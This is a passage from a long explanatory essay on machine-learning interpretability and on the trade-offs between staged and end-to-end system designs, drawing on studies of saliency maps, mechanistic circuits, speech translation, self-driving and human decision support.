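SmoothGrad partly failed, although it pointed to diseased spots more often than Grad-CAM. A map can therefore look right to a plant expert and still depend little on what the classifier learned. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), SplitLRP's maps stayed almost identical (correlation about 1.00) after the researchers randomised the last three layers of an image classifier. But *GNN-VIEW* (2026) reports good results for integrated gradients on a weather model, where the explanations depended on the trained weights. Larger networks don't solve the problem either. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) found that heatmaps didn't steadily get better at picking out the relevant part of an image as models grew.

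The 2018 results therefore don't justify dismissing all heatmaps, but a team that wants to rely on one has to test it on its own network. Passing is only a minimum requirement. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that a method can pass both tests and still be uninformative for the task.

### Does an explanation have to be wrong?

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin raised an objection that no such test could answer. She argued that an explanation that matched a network perfectly would make the network unnecessary, while one simpler than the network must be wrong for some inputs. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, quote her claim that post-hoc methods "do not provide enough detail to understand what the black box is doing". Rudin recommended interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, and denied that they have to be less accurate.

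Her argument is strong against an explanation meant to stand in for the whole network. Suppose a simple rule agrees with a bank's network on 95 loan applications out of 100. The other five applicants would get a false account of the network's decision, and nobody could tell from the rule alone who they were. Even perfect agreement on the available cases wouldn't be enough, as the formulas for grey envelopes showed.

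An approximation can still serve a limited purpose. Near x = 3, the function x² is close to the line 6x − 9. At x = 3.1 the line gives 9.6 and the function 9.61, but at x = 10 they give 51 and 100. The line is accurate enough to estimate the effect of a small change at 3. LIME's simple models work in the same way, and Kästner and Crook note that these models have helped people judge which of two classifiers is better. But the user needs to know how far from the case being explained the approximation holds, and LIME's weights alone don't show that.

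Some post-hoc explanations state a single fact about a network rather than describe all of it. If the bank tells an applicant that another 200 euros a month would have secured the loan, it can check this by running the network again with the higher figure. Rudin's argument that a simplified copy must be wrong somewhere doesn't apply here, because such a fact isn't a copy of the network. It may be all the applicant needs, but an engineer looking for a fault probably needs more.

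### Explanations that run alongside the prediction

Lobet and Chiaromonte warn that even a model built to explain itself can produce a prediction and an explanation together without using the explanation to make the prediction. They call the results "parallel rationalizations". The driving network that chose an action and a reason separately is an example. In other models, the explanation comes first but then passes through so much further computation that its effect on the answer is hard to follow.

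Lobet and Chiaromonte therefore require that the explanation lead directly to the prediction through a simple operation. Their own design, the PiNet, computes

y = a + π1(x)·z1 + π2(x)·z2 + … + πn(x)·zn

where the z values are features that people can read, such as pixels. A neural network chooses the weights, π, anew for each input x. The weights form a heatmap, and the last step uses exactly these weights to compute the answer. A concept bottleneck model with a weighted sum works the other way round, with fixed weights and learned concept values, which is where leakage can enter.

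The formula doesn't ensure that the weights make sense. If two pixels have a brightness of 1, the weights 5 and 0 give the same score as 0 and 5. The network that chooses the weights can also use the whole photograph, so it might recognise a cat by the litter box beside it and then put all the weight on the cat. Lobet and Chiaromonte recognise such problems and add three criteria for judging explanations. An explanation should pick out the relevant evidence, shouldn't depend heavily on context, and should contain enough information to recover the prediction. In their experiments, PiNets found the relevant pixels about as well as Grad-CAM did, without a loss of accuracy.

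When an answer was wrong, an engineer could see which pixels had raised the score and by how much. To find out why those pixels got their weights, the engineer would have to look inside the network that computed them.

### Working parts inside a trained network

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to find out what the parts of a trained network do and how they work together. Kästner and Crook compare it to biology, because training organises the network in ways that no engineer designed. They argue that explaining a network's answers one at a time doesn't reveal how it will behave in new situations, which people need to know to use it safely.

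Researchers found that CLIP, a model that matches phrases to images, would classify an apple as a phone if somebody stuck a paper label reading "phone" on it. A heatmap could highlight the label but not explain why CLIP had relied on the label instead of the fruit. The researchers also found neurons in CLIP that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This explained the mistake and made it possible to predict others like it.

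The same paper describes a more complete analysis, in which Chris Olah and colleagues traced how the first five layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, detect curves. Early neurons respond to simple edges, later ones combine these into lines and short curves, and the last ones respond to longer curves. A group of connected parts like this is called a circuit, and this one contains about 50,000 adjustable numbers. The researchers tested the curve neurons on photographs and on artificial curves with different colours and fillings, to check that they didn't respond only to particular curved objects. One of the researchers then set the weights of a new network by hand to follow the same steps, and it responded to images in much the same way.

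Rebuilding the circuit is good evidence that the researchers understood it. But that understanding would help explain a wrong classification only if the network had missed or invented a curve, because later layers combine curves with many other features to produce an answer. Kästner and Crook concede that this research takes far more time, money and skill than applying a ready-made method. They expect these demands to fall as researchers find the same patterns in several networks, and consider them justified mainly where mistakes are dangerous.

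A plausible name for part of a network is weak evidence that the part does what the name suggests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotions in a dead salmon. It warns that heatmaps, probes, sparse autoencoders and even some causal tests can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) repeated the 2018 check with sparse autoencoders and found that features from random networks could get scores similar to those from trained ones.

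Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and made parts of the autoencoder random. These partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, and fully trained ones scored 0.90. When the researchers used the features to change the model's behaviour, the scores were 0.73 and 0.72. In artificial data whose true features were known, three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of them. Some features may still be real, but these scores can't show which. A more convincing test is to predict a particular change in the network's answer and then produce it.

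### Networks with most connections removed

In most networks, a single neuron takes part in many unrelated tasks, which makes circuits hard to separate. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) changed the training to prevent this. They trained small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, on Python code. During training, they repeatedly set all but the largest weights to zero, until only about one weight in a thousand was left in the sparsest models.

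They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, each with two possible continuations. For each task, a program searched for the smallest set of parts that could still perform it, with every other part frozen at its average value. The resulting circuits were about one sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary network that predicted code equally well. When the researchers instead froze only the parts in the circuit, the models became much worse at the task.

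One task was to close a piece of text with the same quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another has a positive output for a double mark and a negative output for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

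Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It marks each opening bracket, averages these marks over all the preceding text and compares the average with a threshold. If the threshold were 0.15, two open brackets in ten symbols would give an average of 0.2, and the model would correctly close both. The same two brackets in 40 symbols would give an average of 0.05, and the model would close only one. Gao and colleagues predicted this kind of error from the circuit, and the complete model did make it on long lists. They also made the model close two brackets where one was right by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment earlier in the code.

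Here an engineer could find the cause of a single wrong answer. The average is an intermediate output with a known meaning, and it explains a wrong bracket after a long list. Ordinary networks of similar ability made the same mistake on long lists, so the circuit may reveal something about them too.

The researchers had chosen three of the apparently simplest circuits to study by hand, and each took about a day. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the most capable models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends this research by explaining many of the remaining weights one at a time, but finds that the method doesn't work for ordinary networks. Most of this evidence therefore supports designing a network to be understood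 rather than explaining an ordinary one afterwards.

Gao and colleagues tried to connect a sparse model to an existing ordinary model by training the sparse one together with "bridges", which translate its internal values into those of the ordinary model. When they changed the sparse model's value for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A similar experiment with a second task had a weaker effect, and they describe the results as preliminary.

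### Reading unspoken steps in a language model

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied ordinary commercial models, mainly Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their method, the Jacobian lens, turns a model's internal values into a ranked list of words that those values make it more likely to write, now or later. If h stands for the values at a middle layer and hfinal for those at the last layer, the researchers compute

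J = average of ∂hfinal/∂h

over a thousand texts. They multiply h by J and then use the model's own final step to turn the result into scores for words. Averaging over many texts separates what the values generally lead the model to say from their effect in one particular text.

Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8. The lens shows the word "spider" in the middle layers, although it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the part of the internal values that stands for "spider" with the part for "ant", and changed nothing else, the answer changed to 6. For the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers.

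They repeated the swap on 50 questions that, like the one about the spider, require one unspoken step. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 gave the answer that matched the swapped-in word in 70 per cent of cases, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 54 per cent. They also checked that the "spider" part didn't just contain the answer 8. Swapping the unspoken word took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answers directly, as it should if the model first identifies the animal and then works out how many legs it has.

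This comes close to oracle substitution inside an end-to-end network. If a model answered 6 when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, an engineer could look for "ant" in the middle layers and replace it with "spider". A change in the answer to 8 would be good evidence that the model had identified the wrong animal. The engineer would learn little from an unchanged answer, because three in ten swaps failed even when the researchers knew the unspoken word. The lens also finds only concepts that are a single item in the model's vocabulary, and its output is mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers.

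A word the lens shows may also have no effect on the answer. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its internal values. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The lens had shown "Spanish" in both cases, but the model had used that part of its internal values only for the question about the author. An engineer who relied on the displayed words alone could blame one that played no part in an error, so each suspected word has to be tested with its own swap.

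Finding the wrong step wouldn't make it easy to fix. In the retinal scanning system, the team could retrain the mapping network without changing the second network. But the weights that led a language model to "ant" also help it answer many other questions, so changing them could affect those answers.

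## How much accuracy does a staged design cost?

Suppose a pipeline has four stages, and each gives the right output 95 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent and any single error ruins the answer, the pipeline is right in

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81

or 81 per cent of cases. With twenty such stages, the figure falls to 36 per cent. To keep a four-stage pipeline at 95 per cent, the designer would need stages that are each right about 98.7 per cent of the time.

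This arithmetic is a common argument against staged designs, but real systems rarely meet both conditions. It also doesn't show how accurate a single network would be. A network that goes straight from photograph to town works from the same smudged postcodes, and only a test on the same letters can show whether it is more than 81 per cent accurate.

### When the multiplication misleads

Errors are seldom independent. A blurred photograph, for example, is hard for several stages at once. If each of four stages fails on 5 cases in 100, the pipeline is right in 95 cases when the failures all fall on the same 5, and in 80 when they never overlap. Independent errors would leave it right in about 81, close to the worst possible result.

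Later stages can also repair errors. Suppose they undo 60 per cent of the mistakes that reach them. Each of the first three stages then does no lasting harm in 98 per cent of cases, but nothing comes after the last stage to repair its mistakes:

0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.95 ≈ 0.89

A translation program that receives "a peace of cake" can infer that the speaker said "piece" because it has learned which phrases are likely.

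A later stage sometimes cannot correct an earlier stage's error because the information it needs has been lost. *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026) describes a system that turns spoken commands into an object and an action. In a noisy recording, the first stage transcribed "Heat down" as "Feet down", and the second stage chose the wrong object and the wrong action. A model that took the sound directly could often recover the intended command in such cases. But it made a different kind of mistake, getting the general idea right but a detail wrong, as when it replaced "rap" with "rock".

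An error's size also has little to do with how much it matters. Jung and Choi (2026), in *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades*, found that a single wrong character in a Korean transcript can change the question being asked, much as confusing "can" with "can't" would in English. Transcription errors reduced the performance of strong and weak language models by about the same proportion. This suggests that the transcripts had already lost the information the models needed, so a better second stage would not have helped much.

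Adding a stage doesn't always make the remaining work easier. In *Embodied Agent Interface*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested 18 language models on planning household tasks in two simulators. They gave the models one job at a time, such as interpreting the goal or choosing the actions, and used existing data or tools for the rest. The models often left out a step, such as opening a closed container before taking something out, and longer plans were less likely to be executable. The researchers also found that splitting a task into subgoals, which is meant to simplify planning, was as complex as choosing the actions. The models are two years old and newer ones presumably plan better, but a designer still has to check that a new stage removes more errors than it adds.

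### Tables of data

The evidence for readable models is strongest when the input is a table, with columns such as age, income and debt. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin argued that it is "a myth that there is necessarily a trade-off" between accuracy and interpretability. She criticised a diagram in DARPA's announcement of its explainable AI programme, which showed such a trade-off but wasn't based on any data. She considered a smooth trade-off atypical when the features mean something on their own, as an applicant's debt does but the brightness of one pixel doesn't.

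One reason to expect this is that many different models can be about equally accurate on the same data. The statistician Leo Breiman called it the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. If m* is the most accurate model available, the effect concerns the set of all models m for which

error(m) ≤ error(m*) + ε

where ε is a difference too small to matter. Suppose a bank tests its models on 1,000 past loans and the best one is right on 80 per cent. That figure has a margin of error of about 2.5 points either way, so the bank has little reason to prefer it to a model that scored 79.5. If thousands of models fall within that range, a few may be simple enough to read.

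A large set makes a simple model more likely but doesn't guarantee one, and somebody still has to look for it. Rudin complained that belief in the trade-off had led many researchers not to look. In the survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), she and her co-authors wrote that simple and accurate models exist for a great many real datasets.

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, tested the claim on 20 tables of data, in a paper that appeared in a journal in 2025. They compared seven common machine-learning models with seven generalised additive models. An additive model for loans might compute

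score = b + f1(age) + f2(income) + f3(debt)

where training determines the shape of each function f. The functions can be curved, so the model can learn that risk falls with age up to 40 and then rises. A person can draw each curve on paper and read off how many points an applicant's age contributed. After 68,500 runs to find good settings for every model, the researchers concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability for tabular data.

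Even if there is no strict trade-off, readable models can still be less accurate on some tabular datasets. A purely additive model can't represent a case in which two inputs matter only in combination. Suppose either of two drugs cures a patient when taken alone, but taking both or neither doesn't. If the four combinations are equally common, an additive model gets at most three of them right, an accuracy of 75 per cent, while a small decision tree can get all four. Designers can add a term for the pair of drugs, but this gives people one more term to read. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) calls the results of Kruschel and colleagues strong evidence against the presumed trade-off, but criticises earlier comparisons for reporting totals over many datasets instead of studying which kinds of data suit which models.

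An additive model has no stages, but the last stage of a pipeline often receives something like a row of a table, such as the vessel widths in the retinal pipeline or the signs in a knee X-ray. Making that stage readable probably reduces accuracy very little. A staged design is more likely to lose accuracy when it turns a photograph or a recording into the table. Even then, the earlier results are mixed. The retinal referral system was as accurate as its end-to-end counterpart, while the concept models for birds were somewhat less accurate than theirs.

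### Speech translation

Researchers have compared the two designs for longer in speech translation than in most fields. A staged system, usually called a cascade, transcribes the speech into text that people can read, then translates that transcript. A direct system uses one network to turn speech into translated text. A newer kind of direct system, the SpeechLLM, combines a network that processes sound with a large language model, so the language model receives the speech instead of a transcript.

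Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues (2025), in *Hearing to Translate*, compared 12 cascades, 4 older direct systems and 6 SpeechLLMs, all with fewer than 32 billion parameters, on 16 collections of recordings. They scored the translations with xCOMET, a program that estimates quality on a scale up to 100. When two systems differ by 2 points, people agree with the ranking about 90 per cent of the time. The table shows averages for translation from English. FLEURS and CoVoST2 consist of read sentences, EuroParl of parliamentary debates and WMT of YouTube videos, many with background noise.

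| System | FLEURS | CoVoST2 | EuroParl | WMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade, Whisper + Aya | 93.2 | 84.5 | 91.4 | 66.2 |
| Cascade, Seamless + Aya | 93.2 | 88.9 | 91.0 | 36.6 |
| Cascade, Canary + Aya | 93.6 | 86.4 | 92.3 | 66.1 |
| Cascade, OWSM + Aya | 91.8 | 84.5 | 90.2 | 53.7 |
| Older direct system, Seamless | 88.6 | 87.4 | 77.1 | 26.6 |
| Older direct system, OWSM | 51.7 | 53.1 | 55.1 | 25.3 |
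| SpeechLLM, Voxtral | 94.7 | 85.0 | 91.4 | 65.2 |
| SpeechLLM, Qwen3-Omni | 94.4 | 87.7 | 91.8 | 66.3 |

The choice of programs for the stages often affects accuracy more than the choice between a staged and a direct design. All four cascades use the language model Aya to translate and differ only in the program that transcribes. Replacing Seamless with Whisper raises the score by almost 30 points on the YouTube videos but lowers it by more than 4 on CoVoST2. OWSM does badly when it translates directly, but a cascade that uses it only to transcribe scores 40 points higher on FLEURS.

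Papi and colleagues conclude that cascades are still the most reliable overall, but that the best SpeechLLMs match or beat them in several settings. When native speakers judged 60 CoVoST2 translations in each of eight language directions, the cascade averaged 81.7 out of 100, Voxtral 80.4 and Seamless 78.3. The order varied by language, with Seamless well ahead from English to Spanish and far behind from English to Chinese.

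#### The same language model in both designs

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the staged design, because the SpeechLLMs and the cascades contain different language models. To separate the two effects, Papi and colleagues also built cascades around Qwen3, the language model inside Qwen3-Omni.

| Test | Qwen3-Omni | Best of the Qwen3 cascades | Whisper + Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLEURS, from English | 94.4 | 93.1 | 92.7 |
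| FLEURS, into English | 93.5 | 92.1 | 92.1 |
| CoVoST2, from English | 87.7 | 88.3 | 84.1 |
| CoVoST2, into English | 85.2 | 84.8 | 82.0 |
| EuroParl, from English | 91.8 | 91.7 | 90.8 |
| EuroParl, into English | 87.4 | 87.9 | 86.2 |
| WMT, from English | 66.3 | 65.0 | 65.0 |

With the best transcriber for each test, the cascade is never more than 1.4 points behind, and it is ahead twice. These differences are smaller than the 2 points that people reliably notice. A designer who had to pick one transcriber in advance and picked Whisper would lose between 1.0 and 3.6 points. So in this comparison, the readable transcript reduced accuracy by a small but noticeable amount at most. Qwen3-Omni required extra training to connect sound to the language model, which may account for some of its lead.

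The difference may be small partly because some SpeechLLMs work much like cascades internally. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Ultravox behaved almost exactly like a cascade with the same language model. The researchers read Ultravox's internal values as words, erased information about the text from those values, and concluded that the model relied on an internal version of the transcript. The finding doesn't apply to all SpeechLLMs, since Qwen2-Audio behaved quite differently. Where it does apply, the direct design has most of the transcript's limitations but doesn't give people a transcript to read.

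#### Where each design does better

Averages hide larger differences between kinds of speech.

| Kind of speech | What Papi and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Background noise | All but one of the SpeechLLMs were at least as robust as the cascades |
| Regional varieties of Chinese | SpeechLLMs scored 14 to 28 per cent lower than on standard Mandarin, cascades 32 to 49 per cent lower |
| Mandarin mixed with English | Voxtral scored 79.1 and the best cascade 78.8 |
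| Emotional speech | Cascades were steadier than all the SpeechLLMs except Qwen3-Omni |
| Whole talks | Cascades with Canary or OWSM lost almost nothing, as did Voxtral, but two other SpeechLLMs lost over 90 per cent |

The result for noise shows how a second stage can make an error worse. In heavy noise, transcription programs sometimes invent text that nobody spoke. The language model has no access to the recording, so it translates the invented text fluently or elaborates on it. A SpeechLLM still has the sound. In Jung and Choi's Korean experiments, an audio model also beat a cascade with a roughly matched language model in noise. But *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* found that cascades were better with background noise. The studies used different models, languages and tasks, so a team that expects noise will have to test both designs on its own recordings.

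Cascades also make it easier to trace faults. Papi and colleagues measured how much worse each system was at working out whom a sentence referred to when that person was a woman rather than a man. With Aya as the translating stage, the gap was between 17.7 and 19.0 per cent, whichever of four programs had transcribed the speech. With Gemma 3, another language model, it was between 25.2 and 26.5 per cent. With Tower+, a model specialised in translation, it reversed slightly, to about 4 per cent in women's favour. The bias clearly came from the second stage, so a team could reduce it by replacing that stage alone, whereas a SpeechLLM with the same bias would need retraining.

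#### Results from 2026

Direct systems have the clearest lead in languages with little recorded and transcribed speech. *NaijaS2ST* (2026) found that they consistently outperformed cascades in Nigerian languages. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the design, because the strongest direct system was Google's Gemini 3.1, while the cascades used smaller translation models. *Ti-Audio* (2026) reports that a SpeechLLM for Tibetan beat the cascades, with a translation score of 22.05 from speech. Gemini 3 Flash scored 25.99 when translating written Tibetan. If the two tests are comparable, the main obstacle for a cascade is getting a good transcript rather than translating it.

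For systems that produce speech, *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models* (2026) tested a single SpeechLLM, a two-stage cascade and a three-stage cascade. They scored 0.880, 0.861 and 0.852 respectively for translation into English, on a scale where 1 is best. We would expect this order if errors accumulate across stages, but the systems used different models, whose quality could explain the order equally well.

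Cascades still do well in competitions. *MLLP-VRAIN UPV system for the IWSLT 2026 Simultaneous Speech Translation task* (2026) describes a cascade that a research group from Valencia entered because cascades had performed best at the same event in 2025 and because the group could choose each part freely.

### Driving

In a conventional self-driving system, one stage detects objects and lanes, another locates the car, a third plans a path, and a fourth converts the path into steering and braking. An end-to-end system uses one network for all four tasks. Engineers usually train it by having it imitate recordings of human drivers or by rewarding it for good driving in a simulator.

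Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024), in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, summarise the usual case for staged and end-to-end systems. Stages make errors easier to trace, but an error in an early stage passes to the later ones and accumulates. In an end-to-end system, training adapts all the internal values to driving, and the parts share one image-processing network instead of each running its own, which saves computing time. They write that people in the field generally see this as a trade-off between safety and explainability. That accurately describes a widespread opinion, but it isn't a measurement. They also say that engineers can easily find the origin of an error in a staged system, which is optimistic because some of the faults in the Tempe crash lay in the rules connecting the stages.

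A third design, which Atakishiyev and colleagues call modular end-to-end planning, trains all the stages together but keeps some outputs that people can read. An influential early example was UniAD, a research system for self-driving from 2023. Its parts track objects, map the road, predict movements, predict which areas will be occupied and plan a path. Engineers train these parts jointly, as in the concept models, with the plan as the main goal. They can also display the tracked objects or the predicted movements.

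UniAD's parts also pass each other long lists of learned numbers that never appear on the screen. Correcting a wrong box may therefore leave the plan unchanged, as with a correction in a hybrid concept model. For the same reason, the accuracy of such a system is weak evidence that a strictly readable one would drive equally well.

#### Benchmark scores and road safety

Researchers often test planning on recordings by giving the system a few seconds of sensor data and measuring how far its planned path is from the one the human driver took. Such a test is cheap and repeatable, but the system's decisions don't affect what happens next. If a network steers one degree too far to the left at 15 metres per second, its path is about 26 centimetres from the human driver's after one second, which is a small error. In the test, the next recording starts with the car back in the middle of the lane.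 On a road, the car would keep drifting, and after five seconds without a correction it would be 1.3 metres off, in a position that appears in few recordings of human driving. Errors accumulate over time in both designs, however few stages they have.

A system can also score well without perceiving its surroundings. Not long after UniAD appeared, researchers showed that a small network could get comparable scores on the same set of recordings from the car's recent movement, without camera images. A car usually carries on roughly as before, so a system can predict the human driver's path well without detecting any pedestrians. A simulator in which the car's actions change what happens next is a better test, but its pedestrians behave only as programmed.

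Measuring road safety directly takes an enormous amount of driving. Road traffic in the United States causes roughly one death per 80 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system is no worse, its vehicles would have to drive about 240 million miles without a death. Crashes with injuries are more common, so measuring their rate takes less driving. But comparing two companies' crash rates still wouldn't show which design is safer, because their cars also differ in sensors, maps, speed and human supervision, and drive in different weather. A fair test would need one company to run both designs in otherwise identical cars on the same roads. Without such a test, how much accuracy a driving system loses by using readable stages remains an open question, even if a benchmark favours one design.

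### Labels

Training a readable stage requires examples of its correct output. To train a detector for a self-driving car, people have to draw a box around every pedestrian and car in the training images. An end-to-end network doesn't need these labels because it learns to imitate the steering and braking already recorded from human drivers.

In speech translation, by contrast, training data is easier to find for a staged system than for a direct one. Papi and colleagues note that there are large collections of transcribed speech and of translated text, so engineers can train each stage of a cascade separately. Recordings paired with translations are scarce. A staged design therefore saves labels if people already produce its intermediate outputs for other reasons, as they do with subtitles and translated books. This advantage is smaller for Tibetan and some Nigerian languages, where transcribed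 speech is also scarce.

A stage can reduce the need for labels. In experiments from 2023, researchers built staged and single-network versions of three systems. One task was to sort satellite images into ten kinds of land, such as forest or housing, after the researchers had covered the images with artificial clouds. Only a fifth of the images kept their labels, and the single network trained on those. The staged system first removed the clouds and then classified the result. The researchers trained its first stage on the other four fifths, using the clear original of each cloudy image but not the kind of land. The staged system was about 11 per cent more accurate.

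The comparison favours the staged system because the single network never used the unlabelled images. Training it on them first, for example by having it fill in missing parts, might have reduced the difference. The experiment shows that extra data is easier to use when a stage has a clear job. In a third version, the researchers trained the classifier only on clear images, and this version was the least accurate. The classifier's training had not included the imperfectly cleaned images that the first stage produced, which is the usual risk of training stages separately.

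### Delay

When stages run one after another, their delays add up. In the experiment with satellite images, the single network needed 64 per cent less time than the faster staged system. In another experiment from the same set, the systems predicted how many stars a Spanish product review had given. The staged system first translated the review into English, which made it much slower than the single network. Its accuracy was less than a percentage point lower, counting predictions within one star as correct.

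An extra stage isn't always the main cause of delay. Papi and colleagues timed several systems on the same hardware. The two-stage Aya cascade and the one-stage SpeechLLM Qwen3-Omni both took about 27 to 34 times as long as the small direct systems, and both contained a large language model. A designer who needs speed may therefore gain more from a smaller model than from merging the stages.

The 2023 experiments also included a remedy called distillation, in which a small network learns to copy the answers of a larger system. The copies of the staged systems ran about as fast as the other small networks and lost little accuracy, but a copy returns only the final answer. If an answer looked doubtful, an operator could run the original pipeline to see its stages, though those stages would only be a post-hoc explanation of the copy's answer.

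### Upkeep

When the input changes, a staged system can be much easier to repair than a single network. The researchers added random noise to the cloudy satellite images, and both kinds of system became far less accurate. They then retrained only the cloud-removing stage, using noisy images without land-type labels, and the staged system's accuracy roughly doubled. The single network would have needed new labelled examples, or some other way of learning from unlabelled ones. The repair resembles the retinal system's after the change of scanner, but here the researchers had caused the problem themselves and knew which stage to retrain.

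The stages are coupled, as Modi and colleagues warn, so every update requires a test of the complete system. If five teams each update one stage of a pipeline four times a year, the pipeline needs 20 full tests a year, compared with 4 for a single network updated four times a year. Somebody also has to keep the format of each intermediate output stable, record which versions work together and store the outputs for later analysis. The amount of extra work depends more on how the teams are organised than on the models. A small team that buys its transcription program may save work overall because the supplier maintains that stage, but the team has to react whenever the supplier changes it.

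### What the designer's categories leave out

An average accuracy score can hide the loss of information that the designer didn't think worth passing on. Transcription programs, for example, often drop hesitations such as "uh" and sentences that the speaker abandons halfway. Züfle, Teleki and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Disfluencies in Speech Translation*, tested whether this matters. They asked 18 people to rate the emotions in 80 passages from English telephone conversations, each with several hesitations or false starts. Each passage came in three forms (the recording, a transcript with the hesitations and a transcript without them), and no rater judged the same passage in more than one form.

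Removing the hesitations from the transcript raised the average rating for sadness by 0.29 and for fear by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 5. It also raised the share of cases in which raters agreed on whether the speaker's mood was positive, negative or neutral, from 61 to 67 per cent. The clean transcript gave a clearer impression, but not necessarily a more accurate one. Züfle and colleagues conclude that a translation should usually keep the hesitations and let the listener interpret them, although a fluent version may be better for live captions.

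A cascade whose first stage deletes hesitations can't restore them in the second. But Züfle and colleagues point out that many direct systems drop them as well, because they too learned from cleaned-up text. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* reports a similar problem with tone of voice. The SpeechLLMs it examined kept information about how a person spoke but didn't use it, which the paper attributes to the training goals, not the design. Removing the readable intermediate output makes it possible for a network to use more of the input, but whether it learns to do so depends on whether the training examples reward it.

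In a staged system, the designers can at least see that a category is missing and add it, for instance by having the transcription stage mark every hesitation. That requires new labels, a new transcript format and a translation stage trained to interpret the marks. Somebody also has to notice the gap and act on it, which Uber did only after the Tempe crash.

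## Do people decide better when they can see the steps?

Many of the corrections described so far came from simulated users, which don't get tired or distracted. Experiments with real people have to measure separately whether they understand the system, trust it, and catch its errors.

Understanding a mail-sorting machine, trusting it, and catching its errors are different things. An operator who understands the machine can predict that it will read a sloppy 3 as an 8. One who trusts it accepts the readings on the screen. Catching errors means typing in 3001 when the screen wrongly shows 8001, but leaving correct readings alone. An operator who trusts the machine completely accepts every reading and catches no errors, and one who knows all about sloppy 3s may still not look at the picture of the digits.

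The operator's overall accuracy is

accuracy = p · a + (1 − p) · b

where p is the share of letters the machine reads correctly, a is how often the operator is right on those letters, and b is how often the operator is right on the others. If p is 0.8, an operator who copies every reading has a = 1 and b = 0, and is right 80 per cent of the time. An operator who catches half the errors but wrongly overrules one correct reading in eight also scores 80 per cent. Overall accuracy alone therefore can't show whether anyone caught an error.

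### Emails and sparrows

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran two online experiments. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, and in the other, 342 people judged which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. The decision aid was a concept bottleneck model with six concepts, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for birds.

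The researchers put each participant in one of four conditions:

| Condition | What participants saw | Accuracy, emails | Accuracy, birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | The email or photograph | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | Also the model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Label with concepts | Also six boxes, blue for a detected concept and grey for an undetected one | 83% | 82% |
| Editable concepts | The same boxes, which participants could switch on or off to update the model's answer | 83% | 83% |

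Each participant judged ten items and never learned which answers were right. The model was right on eight of the ten, so a participant who always copied it would have scored 80 per cent.

All three kinds of help were significantly better than none on emails, but only the two concept conditions were on birds. However, neither concept condition was significantly better than the label alone in either experiment, and chance could explain the differences of two to four points.

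Visible concepts did help people resist wrong advice about emails. When the model was wrong, participants who saw the concepts were right 68 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for those who saw only the label. Since the model was wrong on two emails in ten, this 13-point gain adds only 0.2 × 13 = 2.6 points to overall accuracy. On the emails the model got wrong, people with no help did about as well as people who saw the concepts. The label alone may therefore have misled some participants, and the concepts may have prevented this, though the difference between the no-help and label-only groups wasn't significant. Participants who could edit the concepts scored between the label-only and visible-concept groups and didn't differ significantly from either.

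Help improved bird identification mainly when the model was right. Participants without help identified 74 per cent of the birds the model got right, compared with 85 per cent for those shown only the label, 90 per cent for those shown the concepts and 89 per cent for those who could edit them. In the formula, help increased a for birds, and visible concepts increased b for emails.

The experimental setup favoured the concepts. Bogani and colleagues chose photographs in which all six bird features were clearly visible, and they removed the senders' addresses from the emails, partly so that participants couldn't rely on clues outside the six concepts. The model's answers depended on how strongly it had detected each concept, but the boxes showed only on or off, so the instructions warned that the same boxes could lead to different answers.

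### The people who never edited

About a third of the participants who could edit the concepts never did (31 of 87 in the email experiment and 30 of 86 in the bird experiment). The others mostly edited sensibly. In the bird experiment, participants changed 33 per cent of the concepts that differed from the recorded value and only 5 per cent of those that matched it. In the email experiment, where the concepts are more a matter of opinion, the figures were 22 and 9 per cent.

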